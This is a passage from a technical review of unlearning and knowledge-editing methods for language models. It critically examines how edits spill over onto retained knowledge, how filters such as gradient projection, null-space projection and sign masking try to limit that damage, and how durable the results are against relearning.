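One figure in the paper also needs correcting. Sondej and colleagues write that the top 50 components account for 36.4% of retain variance in Llama, but in their own table the top 100 account for only 14.42%. The figure makes sense as a share of the variance within the 400 components they analysed, which together hold 27.84% of the total. The top 50 would then hold about 10% of all retain variance, which fits between the top 30 (8.09%) and the top 100. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B, 30.5%, fits neither reading. The top 30 components there already hold 35% of the retain variance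 within the top 400, so the top 50 must hold at least that much.

### Truncating and perturbing the weights

Damaging a direction is a more direct way to find out what it does. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the SVD of each MLP weight matrix in LLaMA3-8B to do this, as motivation for an editing filter called REVIVE.

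In their truncation test, they rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest components and ran the model on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They measured the components' "energy" as the sum of their singular values, rather than the more common sum of squares. The components with the top 5% of the energy recovered about 62.6% of the original performance. The strongest components have above-average singular values, so this 5% of the energy comes from fewer than 5% of the components, or at most about 200 of 4,096.

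The truncated model's recovered performance looks less impressive next to what guessing would score. The four tasks ask whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and how one sentence follows from another (RTE and NLI). *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* reports that always giving the more common answer on MRPC is right 68.38% of the time. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%. If the intact model scored 80% on such a task, a truncated model that only guessed would still recover 62.5% of the intact model's performance.

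The truncated model's score of 62.6% could in principle reflect no understanding at all, though that reading is probably too harsh. Elsewhere in the paper, models that have collapsed after thousands of edits score close to zero on GLUE, well below chance, presumably because they no longer give valid answers. Compared with them, the truncated model has kept at least the ability to answer in the right form. A score measured relative to chance would show how much more it has kept.

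Zhang and colleagues' perturbation test avoids this problem because it compares bands of components with each other. They divided the components into ten bands, each with a tenth of the energy, and added a random change of the same overall size to one band at a time. Changes to the top two bands hurt performance sharply, while changes to the bottom three did little or no harm.

The interpretation depends on which side of the matrix they perturbed. In the main version, the random change maps one band's input directions to random output directions. For an input x, this adds noise proportional to how far x extends, on average, along the band's input directions. Since the output directions are random for every band, later layers should be about equally sensitive to the noise from each. The main version therefore mostly shows that real inputs extend furthest along the top input directions. This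 is another form of the argument from the variance table, and it provides little evidence about what those directions encode.

They also ran the reverse test, perturbing the output directions of one band and mixing in all the input directions. In this test, the noise has the same average size for every band and differs only in direction. The top bands were again the most fragile. This is better evidence of importance, because it suggests that later layers respond more strongly to noise along the top output directions than to equal noise along other directions.

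Removing the smallest singular values isn't always harmless. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix. But in two of the three MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

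### Weight directions and activation directions

These tests use the singular directions of weight matrices, which are different from the principal components in the variance table. The top singular direction is the input direction that the matrix amplifies most, regardless of which inputs it receives. Suppose a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 1, while its inputs typically vary by 0.1 along the first and by 5 along the second. The first coordinate is the top singular direction, and the second is the top principal component. The second also contributes more to the output, which varies by 5 along it and by 1 along the first.

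Weight directions can be found without any text, so they can't depend on a poor choice of sample. Zhang and colleagues give this reason for using them, and criticise an earlier editing method that derives its protected directions from activations on Wikipedia facts. They argue from how the two sets of directions are defined and don't measure how much the sets overlap. Their input-side test is weak evidence that the sets do overlap, since real inputs seem to extend furthest along the top weight directions.

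Activation directions are more natural to use for spillover because the matrix's existing amplification doesn't enter the dot product a · x. On the output side, the important factor is how later layers respond to a change in the matrix's output, and Zhang and colleagues show that the top output directions of the weights carry some information about that response. A result for one kind of direction is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

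RepSelect uses a third kind of direction, taken from the weight gradient. Sondej and colleagues repeated the variance comparison with these directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the forget/retain ratio falls from 3.9 in the top tier to 1.2 in the bottom tier, close to the 4.3 and 1.4 in the table above. The result is therefore fairly similar for RepSelect's directions, and the same doubts about what it means apply.

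### Unlearning in one band at a time

Unlike the tests so far, the one by Sondej and colleagues involves unlearning. They projected their unlearning update onto one band of weight-gradient components, on both the activation and the gradient side, and discarded the rest. They then measured how likely the model was to give the unwanted answers, both right after unlearning and during a relearning test. The paper's standard protocol keeps disruption on Wikipedia text below a fixed limit, so the comparison shows how much unlearning each band yields for similar damage.

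With updates confined to lower-variance bands, the model generally forgot more before the relearning test and recovered less during it. This is the strongest evidence for avoiding the top components when unlearning, because it directly compares the components an editor could choose to update. It also shows what the variance table could not, that an update confined to low components can remove more for the same damage even though they have less forget variance relative to retain variance.

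One likely reason is that there are so many low-variance directions. For small edits, the benefit is proportional to the size of the change, while the squared disturbance is proportional to the square of that size. Suppose one direction needs a change of size 1 to achieve some amount of unlearning. If the change is split among 100 equally useful and equally sensitive directions, each needs a change of only 1/100, and the total squared disturbance is 100 × (1/100)², or 1/100 of what it was. Each low-variance direction is less useful than this example assumes, as Sondej and colleagues acknowledge, but the lowest band contains everything beyond rank 1,024, which is about 3,000 directions in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The band test therefore supports using the low-variance directions as a group, but it doesn't show that any one of them is specific to the forget set.

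The measure may also understate the damage from editing low-variance bands. Average disruption on Wikipedia text mostly reflects common words, and Quemy's results suggest that low-variance directions matter most for rare ones. An edit to those directions could damage knowledge of an obscure town or person and hardly change the average. Quemy studied the residual stream and didn't edit any weights, so this risk still needs to be checked.

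An exception to the pattern appeared when Sondej and colleagues unlearned answers that encourage animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B. Editing the higher-variance bands seemed to remove more of this behaviour at first, but more of it returned in the relearning test. Anyone who measured only the immediate result would therefore have chosen the bands where unlearning was less durable. As Sondej and Yang had warned, a behavioural tendency may depend on common directions more than a niche fact does, so editing those directions could have a larger immediate effect.

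## Measuring how much an edit disturbs the shared directions

In the band test, Sondej and colleagues chose which components their update could affect. Gradient ascent, NPO and most other methods don't offer this choice, so their users have to find out afterwards which components the edit affected. They can compare the model's activations on the same text before and after the edit, or inspect the weight update.

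### Change in the activations

Xiao and colleagues compare activations with a measure they call the change ratio. Let hₒ be the vector that an MLP outputs at some token of the forget set before unlearning, and hᵤ the vector it outputs at the same token afterwards. For the principal component vₖ,

change ratioₖ = |(hᵤ − hₒ) · vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − hₒ) · vⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all components. The ratios add up to 1, so each is the share of the movement that lies along one component. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent moved the activations mostly along the first few components, and most of the others barely changed. The pattern was the same for NPO, for RMU and for MLP Breaking, a loss that turns each MLP's outputs to right angles with the original ones. It also held when only LoRA adapters were trained.

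Their Theorem 1 offers an explanation. After unlearning, the average squared movement over the forget set satisfies

average of ((hᵤ − hₒ) · vₖ)² ∝ σₖ² + a small noise term,

where σₖ² is the variance of the original activations along vₖ. The proof follows one training step at a time. A step computed on one token, with gradient g, moves the representation of any other token by −ηKg. Here η is the step size, and K is a matrix that describes how strongly a weight change made for one input carries over to another. If K is the same multiple of the identity matrix for every pair of inputs, each step moves every representation straight along −g. The squared movement along vₖ then depends only on how large the gradients typically are along vₖ, and the proof argues that this is proportional to σₖ². Many small independent steps add up to the result above.

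The theorem assumes that representations respond linearly to small weight changes, that K is nearly the same for all pairs of inputs, that the gradients follow the principal components of the activations, and that the steps are small and independent.

For the weights of a single matrix, the spillover identity shows that K is exactly the identity matrix multiplied by a · x, the dot product of the two inputs. Treating K as constant, as the theorem does, therefore means assuming that an edit to the Paris fact changes the matrix's output by the same amount for the Paris fact, the Madrid fact and "The library is quiet". Because the theorem assumes complete spillover, it can't explain why spillover happens.

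Independence is also doubtful, because an unlearning run tends to push in the same direction at every step. Random steps partly cancel, so their squared total grows in proportion to the number of steps, while that of a consistent push grows with the square of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a consistent push as large as the random part of each step would contribute 100 times as much to the squared total. RMU has such a push, because its random target is the same for every forget-set token and is no more likely to point along the top components than along others. The proof handles this push by treating the target vector as small. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem here.

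Even if the theorem is right, the change ratio should be less concentrated than the variance, because it uses absolute movement and the theorem describes squared movement. For example, if three components have variances of 100, 4 and 1, the first holds 95% of the variance. Their typical movements are in the ratio 10 : 2 : 1, so the first has a change ratio of about 77%. The main text says that the change ratio mirrors the variance profile, but the appendix correctly includes the square root.

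The top components can move the most even when an edit affects all components equally, so this pattern doesn't show that unlearning singles them out. If an edit shrank every activation by 10%, the movement along each component would be a tenth of the activation's original extent along it. The top components would again move the most, in the proportions that the theorem predicts, but no component would have moved more than any other relative to its normal variation. Dividing each component's movement by its standard deviation first shows whether the top components were hit especially hard.

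When Xiao and colleagues added CIR to RMU or to MLP Breaking, most of the movement still fell on the first few components, even though CIR removes top components from both sides of each weight update. One reason may be that the most common directions among output gradients aren't necessarily those along which the outputs vary most. Edits to earlier layers also change the input of every later MLP. Filtering the weight updates therefore doesn't guarantee that the activations will move only along low-variance directions. Their own method, which leaves the top components out of the loss, shifted the movement to lower-ranked components when they added it to CIR.

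All of these ratios come from forget-set text, where an edit is supposed to change something. Measuring disruption would require computing the same movements on retain text and reporting their total size alongside the ratio, because the ratio doesn't show it.

### Where the weight update lies

Sondej and colleagues inspect the weight update, ΔW. Multiplying ΔW by a component gives the change in output for an input of length 1 along that component, and the squared length of the result measures how strongly the update acts there. They add this up over the top 50 components of the forget-set MLP inputs and divide by the total for all 400 components they analysed:

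share = ‖ΔW V₅₀‖² / ‖ΔW V₄₀₀‖²,

where V₅₀ and V₄₀₀ hold the components as columns and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They compare RepSelect with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted copies of its own predictions. They leave out RMU because it changes too few layers for a layer-by-layer comparison. For reference, they also include an attacker who fine-tunes the original model on forget-set data for 50 steps.

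| Model | Four baselines | Fine-tuning attacker | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 33–41% | 34% | about 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | 50–62% | within the same range | about 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, four layers | 25–41% | 17–27% | 8–12% |
| Qwen3-8B, four layers | 28–84% | not given | 10–12% |

An update spread evenly over the 400 components would have 50/400, or 12.5%, in the top 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baselines have about three times that and RepSelect about half. In the last two models, RepSelect is close to an even spread, so there it treats the top components much like the others and doesn't really avoid them. The highest baseline figures, 74 to 84%, all come from the last layer of Qwen3-8B. (The paper's own summary puts the baselines at 25 to 60%, which leaves that layer out.)

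The variance of the activations is enough to explain the baselines' high shares. The update is a sum of products g aᵀ, so multiplying it by vₖ gives a sum of output gradients, each weighted by a · vₖ. These weights are largest where activations vary most. If the gradients were unrelated to the activations, the shares would follow the forget-set variance. In the earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components hold at least half of the variance within the 400. The baselines' updates are less concentrated than that, perhaps because they use a variant of Adam, which tends to even out step sizes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the top 50 hold at least 55% of that variance, which is consistent with the baselines' shares there.

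RepSelect's share, by contrast, is low by design, because the directions it shrinks overlap heavily with these components. The 6% confirms that the filter works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that avoiding the top components is a good idea.

The shares also exclude any part of the update outside the 400 components. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 input directions at this point, so an evenly spread update would have only 1.2% in the top 50. If a tenth of a baseline's update lay within the 400, a share of 34% would be 3.4% of the whole update. Most of RepSelect's update could lie beyond rank 400, where this measure can't detect it.

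Combining the shares with the retain variance gives a rough estimate of how much extra disruption a high share implies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components hold about 10% of the retain variance and the other 350 hold about 18%. If two updates of equal size lie within these 400 components, one might have 37% in the top 50 and the other 6%. Assuming each is spread evenly within the two groups and the components are uncorrelated on retain text, the first causes about 1.8 times as much average squared change in the outputs on that text. This difference is modest, so any larger advantage of RepSelect over the baselines would have to come from elsewhere, such as the components beyond rank 400 or its filter on the gradient side.

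Sondej and colleagues argue that fine-tuning easily reverses ordinary unlearning because the attacker's update and the unlearning update have similar shares of their size in the top components. Xiao and colleagues find something similar with a recovery ratio, which tracks how much of the movement along each component is undone by relearning. Similar shares are weak evidence for Sondej and colleagues' explanation. Two updates can both have 34% of their size in the top 50 components but use different components within that set, or change the output in unrelated directions when the same component is active. Measuring the cosine between the attacker's update and each unlearning update would test the explanation more directly.

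### Drift over many edits

A single factual edit is usually small, but edits accumulate. Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, to apply 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. The edits came from CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts for the model to adopt. After each round, they tested whether the edits had worked on both the edited prompts and paraphrases, and ran the model on GLUE.

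They also tracked the top singular directions of the weight matrices, which differ from the principal components of the activations. They kept the strongest components, up to 10% of the sum of the singular values, and used two measures of drift:

- Subspace similarity rebuilds the original matrix and the edited matrix from their strongest components alone, then takes the cosine between the two. It starts at 1.
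- Vector similarity takes one of the strongest singular vectors of the edited matrix and computes its cosine with each singular vector of the original. At the start, a vector matches itself and is at right angles to all the others.

Edit success and GLUE scores held steady for about the first ten rounds, then fell quickly and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Subspace similarity stayed near its starting value in the early rounds, then drifted, and dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual singular vectors rotated more gradually and were nearly perpendicular to their original directions by round 20.

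The model was already failing about five rounds, or 500 edits, before subspace similarity fell sharply, although Zhang and colleagues describe the decline in similarity as closely mirroring the decline in behaviour. The large late drop therefore can't have started the collapse, but the gradual turning of individual vectors might have. Subspace similarity could also miss early damage to the weaker directions in the group, because the largest singular values dominate the measure.

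Both measures can also fall without any damage to the original directions. Suppose a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 1, and repeated edits raise the second factor to 21. The second coordinate is now the strongest direction, so if we keep only the top component, both similarities with the original drop from 1 to 0, even though the matrix still multiplies the first coordinate by 10. A model with such a matrix might still fail, because the enlarged second coordinate would overwhelm the first. A fall in similarity can therefore mean either that the edits destroyed the old structure or that they added a larger component to it.

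The run also doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because other things change as edits accumulate. The total size of the update grows, later edits overwrite earlier ones, and MEMIT computes each round's changes from activations in an already damaged model. Any of these could both lower GLUE scores and rotate the singular vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude only that collapse is associated with the loss of these directions. Their earlier perturbation test is better evidence of cause because they chose which directions to disturb, though they used random noise rather than real edits.

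### Training models that share less

An ideal test of whether sharing causes the damage would vary only how much the two kinds of content share, keeping the model, data and unlearning method the same. Earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead trained six models that separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Each has 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text.

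A training method called SGTM (selective gradient masking) controlled the separation. In each layer, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. When the model trains on a biology article, SGTM updates only these reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches them off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. The six models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps and trained normally before that.

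To measure the separation, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each article's final-layer vectors and compared the averages for biology articles with those for all other articles. By three different measures, more SGTM moved the two groups further apart, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared the ordinary articles with articles on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. SGTM treats these two groups the same way, but they still separated, by a quarter to a third as much.

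They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods: WGA (weighted gradient ascent), WDR (weight divergence regularisation) and RMU. WGA is a form of GradDiff that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, and its loss doesn't use the biology text. They tried four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

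| Method | How much lower the retain cost was in the most separated models than in the normally trained one | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | None; the normally trained model did worst at every level of forgetting |
| RMU | About 4 times | The 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | Standard errors overlap |

The WGA result is the most convincing, because the models fall into the same two groups on retain loss as on separation: those with up to 40% SGTM and those with 60% or more. If the improvement came only from a general benefit of the unusual training, there would be no obvious reason for both measures to jump at the same point. The RMU result matters less in practice because RMU's retain losses were about a hundredth the size of WDR's, so even a fourfold reduction is small. WDR may depend less on separation because nothing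 in its loss function targets biology, but the error ranges overlap, so the effect could also be close to zero.

Performance fell more on articles about neighbouring subjects than on the rest, as expected from spillover, and no method included these articles in training to protect them. Under WGA and WDR, the more separated models again did better on these articles. The results for RMU were less clear.

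This is the best evidence so far that sharing causes part of the damage, but it has a confounder. SGTM was designed to store a subject in a chosen part of the network, so more SGTM probably also means that biology sits in fewer weights. Unlearning might do less damage for that reason alone, even if the representations overlapped just as much. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than the overlap. The six models also started from different losses, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting in each. The researchers measured separation in the final layer's averaged vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage comes from overlap along the top principal components in the MLPs where edits are made.

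Weaker support comes from models trained for much longer than usual. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later suddenly starts to do well on new data. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applied the same unlearning methods to networks saved before and after this jump. Most were image classifiers, but one was a language transformer trained on a task similar to TOFU, a benchmark of made-up facts. The grokked networks forgot in fewer steps and lost less accuracy on other data. Their gradients for the forget and retain sets were also less similar, which by the cosine identity should mean less spillover.

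Part of that advantage existed before any unlearning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the grokked ResNet started at 80.7% test accuracy and the earlier checkpoint at 73.7%. After unlearning with SCRUB, which trains the network to match its original outputs only on retained data, the grokked network was 8 to 9 points ahead, compared with about 7 before.

The forgetting scores are also hard to interpret. Liang and Li removed only 15% or 50% of the pictures in two of the classes and counted lower accuracy on the removed pictures as better. With SCRUB and a smaller network, that accuracy was 25% for the earlier checkpoint and under 4% for the grokked one. But a network never trained on those pictures would presumably still recognise many of them from training on the rest of the class. Accuracy that low suggests the edit damaged the network's ability to recognise the whole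 class, which is a form of spillover.

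## Filtering an update against data the model should keep

Most people who want to edit a model can't retrain it so that it shares less, as Wybitul and colleagues did, but they can change the update before applying it. The simplest filters compute a second gradient on retain text and remove any part of the unlearning update that conflicts with that gradient.

### Subtracting the retain gradient

The idea comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to lose the earlier ones. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores examples from each earlier task and compares each new gradient with the gradients on those examples. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) explains that GEM changes the new gradient when it forms an obtuse angle with a stored task's gradient, because the step would then raise that task's loss. GEM solves a small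 optimisation problem to find the nearest gradient that harms none of the tasks. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) greatly reduced the computation by requiring only that the average loss on the stored examples doesn't rise, which takes a single dot product to check.

For unlearning, let f be the gradient of the forget objective, the quantity that the run tries to lower (in gradient ascent, the negated loss on the forget set). Let r be the gradient of the retain loss. A step of size η changes the weights by −ηf and the retain loss by about −η(f · r). If f · r is negative, the retain loss rises, and A-GEM subtracts the part of f that lies along r:

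f′ = f − ((f · r) / (r · r)) r.

Now f′ · r = 0, so the step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. If f · r is zero or positive, the original step does not increase the retain loss to first order, so f stays as it is.

Suppose we add Italy to the earlier example, so that France, Spain and Italy have the activations (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1), and the same output gradient. As before, the unfiltered update for France moves France's output by 10 units and each of the others by 9. If Spain is the retain set, the filter subtracts 9/10 of Spain's activation from France's, leaving (0.3, 1, −0.9, 0). The filtered update moves Spain's output by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 units and France's by 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, but it still moves Italy's by 0.9, almost half as far as France's.

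Protecting more facts helps. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the retain gradients of several texts, the filter becomes

f′ = f − U Uᵀ f.

With two capitals in the retain set, the spillover onto a capital outside it falls to 32% of the effect on France, and with ten it falls to 9%. A single gradient averaged over the retained capitals would work equally well, because the edit harms them all equally. Averaging is less safe when the effects differ, because a step that raises the loss on Spain and lowers it on Italy by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) notes that A-GEM can allow this kind of forgetting.

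The filter also weakens the edit. France's output now moves by 1.9 units instead of 10, so the same amount of unlearning needs a step about five times as large. At the 84% overlap that Sondej and Yang measured between Paris and Madrid, the step would need to be about 3.4 times as large. The guarantee holds only for small steps, so a larger step can bring back some of the damage.

### Projection in language models

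*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the subspace version, called GU, to existing unlearning methods. It proves that an update leaves the loss on every retain text unchanged to first order exactly when the update is at right angles to the gradients of all those losses. Among such updates, the projected gradient lowers the forget objective fastest. The retain loss can still drift, but by no more than an amount that grows with the square of the step size.

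In practice the guarantee covers less than this. GU estimates the retain directions from small batches, and projects only the updates to the last few layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix. It also computes the retain gradient from the KL divergence between the current model and the original. This divergence is at its minimum when the run starts, so its gradient is zero and there is no retain direction to remove from the first update.

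The optimiser causes another problem. To allow for Adam, GU divides each entry of both gradients by Adam's running estimate of its typical size, and projects these rescaled gradients. It then undoes the division and passes the result to Adam, which divides again. To keep the retain loss level, the final step would have to be at right angles to the original retain gradient. The algorithm as written makes it perpendicular to the rescaled one. (An ablation in the same paper describes a different rescaling that would avoid this.)

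The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with three model sizes and three forget-set sizes, for 72 comparisons. They measured how easily the model could still reproduce the forget and retain answers from partial prompts, as well as privacy and general usefulness. Retention improved in 66 comparisons, while forgetting got worse in 21. In 29 comparisons, no measure got worse. Those 29 are the clearest evidence for the filter, because a weaker edit could also improve retention at the expense of forgetting.

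The other cases are hard to interpret, as a test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions shows. Weighted gradient ascent alone reduced the model to guessing on both these questions and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Adding GU brought MMLU accuracy back up from 25.5% to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%. But it also raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 24.6% to 38.2%, about two thirds of the way back to the original model's score.

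In a separate test, one retain direction worked about as well as 32. That would make sense if the edit harms most of the retain text in much the same way, as in the capitals example.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, protect the activations of retain text instead of its gradients. They edit the last MLP matrix in a few neighbouring layers, using a loss that turns the model's internal vectors for forget text away from their original directions. For each matrix, they run retain text through the original model, collect the inputs k and average the products k kᵀ. The eigenvectors of this average resemble principal components, except that nobody has subtracted the mean, so the filter protects the mean as well. No retain input extends along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which make up the null space. If P projects onto that space, the filtered update ΔW P satisfies

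ΔW P k = 0

for every input k in the sample. The matrix's outputs on those inputs don't change at all, however large the step, which is a stronger guarantee than gradient projection gives. It is also more restrictive, because it rules out changes to the output that would do the retain text no harm.

Fang and colleagues found the strict null space too restrictive for unlearning because forget text uses many of the same directions as retain text, so they keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold τ. This limits the average squared change in the outputs to τ times the squared size of the update, rather than guaranteeing no change. With forgetting at its strongest setting, they lower τ until the removal starts to fail, then choose a value slightly above that point. The resulting filter is fairly strict and still allows forgetting, but this procedure doesn't establish that the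 remaining damage is small.

On Zephyr-7B, KUDA lowered average WMDP accuracy from 51.6% to 28.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU did almost as well, with 28.4% on WMDP and 56.9% on MMLU. The gap between the methods was much wider on Qwen3-8B, where KUDA reached 27.1% on WMDP and 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.3% and 60.0% for RMU.

Those comparisons change the loss, the layers and the filter together. An ablation changes only how retain text is protected, replacing the projection with ordinary training on the retain set, as in GradDiff. Its two tasks are WMDP, with harmless text on related subjects as the retain set, and forgetting the Harry Potter books while keeping facts from a fan wiki.

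| Task and forgetting loss | Retention with retain-set training | Retention with projection |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, KUDA's loss | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| WMDP, RMU's loss | 51.9 | 51.2 |
| Harry Potter, KUDA's loss | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| Harry Potter, RMU's loss | 58.4 | 53.6 |

The amount of forgetting was similar within each pair, except in the last row, where projection also made forgetting somewhat worse. Projection clearly helped with KUDA's own loss but not with RMU's, so it does not help every unlearning method. Fang and colleagues also tested KUDA against three attacks, but none of them fine-tunes the model, so the results don't show whether relearning would restore the removed content.

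### Masking single weights

A mask is a simpler filter that allows or blocks the change to each weight separately. Selective synaptic dampening, an earlier method for image classifiers, shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important to the forget set compared with the training data as a whole. SalUn, also developed for image models, trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set.

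*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masks the update by sign. The method keeps an entry fᵢ of the unlearning gradient only if the matching entry rᵢ of the retain gradient has the same sign, and sets the rest to zero. To first order, a step with learning rate η changes the retain loss by −η times the sum of fᵢrᵢ over all weights. The mask keeps only the terms in which fᵢrᵢ is positive, so every remaining weight change lowers the retain loss to this order. Projection only makes the sum zero, so changes to some weights can still raise the retain loss if changes to others lower it by the same amount.

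One step in GU appears to do the reverse. After projecting, GU adds back some parts of the forget gradient along directions where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Its rationale is that these parts lower the retain loss, but with the signs as printed, they raise it. GEM removes components of this kind, and MUDMAN masks them. Zhou and colleagues warn that rules of this type may void the guarantee.

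Because the mask uses only the sign of the retain gradient, it treats nearly zero entries the same as large ones. For weights that hardly affect retain text, the sign is mostly noise, so the mask will block about half of the updates to them, even though those updates are harmless. MUDMAN reduces the noise by using a running average of retain gradients over many batches.

MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, and computes the unlearning gradient from that copy. The tests covered Python coding and biology in three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured results after relearning. MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attacker, by a reported 40%, and most of the gain came from the mask. The settings were tuned separately for each version, so the mask's benefit probably doesn't come only from a smaller step. But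 the ablation compared the mask with no mask, not with a random mask of the same size.

A study of image classifiers suggests that this comparison matters. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning one class of pictures at a time from ResNet-18, a small image network, by training on random labels for that class. The paper compares the same training with SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, and no mask. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, the forgotten class was equally easy to recover from the network's internal vectors in all three cases, within the margin set by the statistical test.

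One reason may be that, before any masking, about 92% of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the last layers, so every version edited mostly the same part of the network. SalUn's masks for different classes also overlapped heavily. A mask based on average squared gradients, the statistic behind selective synaptic dampening, covered nearly the same weights as SalUn's and gave the same result.

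The finding doesn't apply directly to MUDMAN. SalUn chooses weights by their forget gradient alone, so the study doesn't test masks that compare forget and retain gradients. It also examines what survives of the forgotten class rather than damage to other content. All three versions did badly on CIFAR-10, where the removed class remained about 52 percentage points easier to recover than in a network that had never seen it, so there was little success to attribute to a better mask. Still, language-model studies could include a random mask as a control, since it is easy to run.

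### Why filters based on retain text leak

In the capitals example, the filter protected Spain fully but Italy only partly. Filters built from retain text share this weakness because a sample never matches the real damage exactly. Sondej and Yang illustrate the weakness with a slice of one weight matrix in Llama-3.2-1B.

They computed the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and checked how the change to each weight would affect the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris", which the edit should also remove, and the Madrid fact, which it should leave alone. They used a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", to decide what to filter out. The disruption of the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the transfer to the paraphrase when they masked single weights, and 5% as large when they masked whole rows and columns.

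The form of the update helps explain the difference. For a single token, the weight in row i and column j contributes (gᵢ g′ᵢ)(aⱼ a′ⱼ) to the effect on another fact with output gradient g′ and activation a′. This is a row factor times a column factor, so the damage forms stripes across the matrix. Within a stripe, the harmful weights differ from fact to fact. Suppose the Rome and Madrid facts have output gradients of opposite sign in one row but otherwise agree in sign. In that row, a mask based on Rome's signs would keep every weight that harms the Madrid fact and block every one that doesn't. Removing a column in which all the capitals have large activations, such as the first one in the worked example, avoids this error.

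The measurement is weak evidence because it covers only part of one matrix, one target, one bystander and one control, and Sondej and Yang did not apply the update. Rome is also an unusually good stand-in for Madrid, and a realistic retain set will contain no such close match for most of what an edit might damage. The ratio doesn't show how much of the intended transfer survived, so a filter that removed nearly the whole update could still score 5%. The comparison also doesn't include A-GEM's projection, which doesn't mask weights, though Sondej and Yang treat the result for single weights as evidence against it. MUDMAN's running average draws on far more text than one control fact, which should reduce the leak.

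Removing whole rows and columns is also crude, because some of the removed coordinates help encode the target. Sondej and Yang therefore switched to removing principal components, which can point in any direction. RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues, also removes such components from the rows and columns of the weight gradient.

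## Removing principal components from an unlearning update

CIR filters the activations and the output gradients before multiplying them, so the shared directions never enter the weight update. RepSelect filters the finished weight gradient instead. A third method, MCU (minor component unlearning) by Xiao and colleagues, applies the filter in the loss.

### CIR, step by step

CIR goes through the forget set repeatedly, and the best runs took 10 to 16 passes. For each batch of text, it does the following in every MLP matrix it trains:

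1. Run the model forwards and backwards, and collect the activation a and the output gradient g at each token.
2. Store copies of these vectors.
3. Remove the shared directions from a, using the components from the end of the previous pass, and do the same for g with its own components.
4. Multiply the filtered vectors, add up the products over all tokens, and take a step with the result.
5. Optionally, train on a batch of retain text.

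CIR computes new components from the stored vectors at the end of each pass, so the first pass stops after step 2.

Step 3 first removes the direction of the mean, then the principal components:

b = a − (a · m) m

c = b − Σᵢ (b · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here m is the mean activation scaled to length 1, and the vᵢ are the top 24 components. For gradients, Sondej and Yang use the top 36.

As written, this isn't quite a projection, because the mean need not be perpendicular to the components. Suppose m is (1, 0) and the only component is (1, 1)/√2. An activation (5, 1) becomes (0, 1) after the first line and (−0.5, 0.5) after the second, which is no longer perpendicular to the mean. Making the directions perpendicular to each other before removing them avoids this.

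In the capitals example, the target fact's activation is (3, 1, 0) and the other fact's is (3, 0, 1). Suppose the principal components are computed from varied text, so that the top component is the first coordinate, which both facts share. Removing it changes the target's activation to (0, 1, 0). The update's spillover onto the other fact's output then falls from 0.9 units to (0 × 3) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0.

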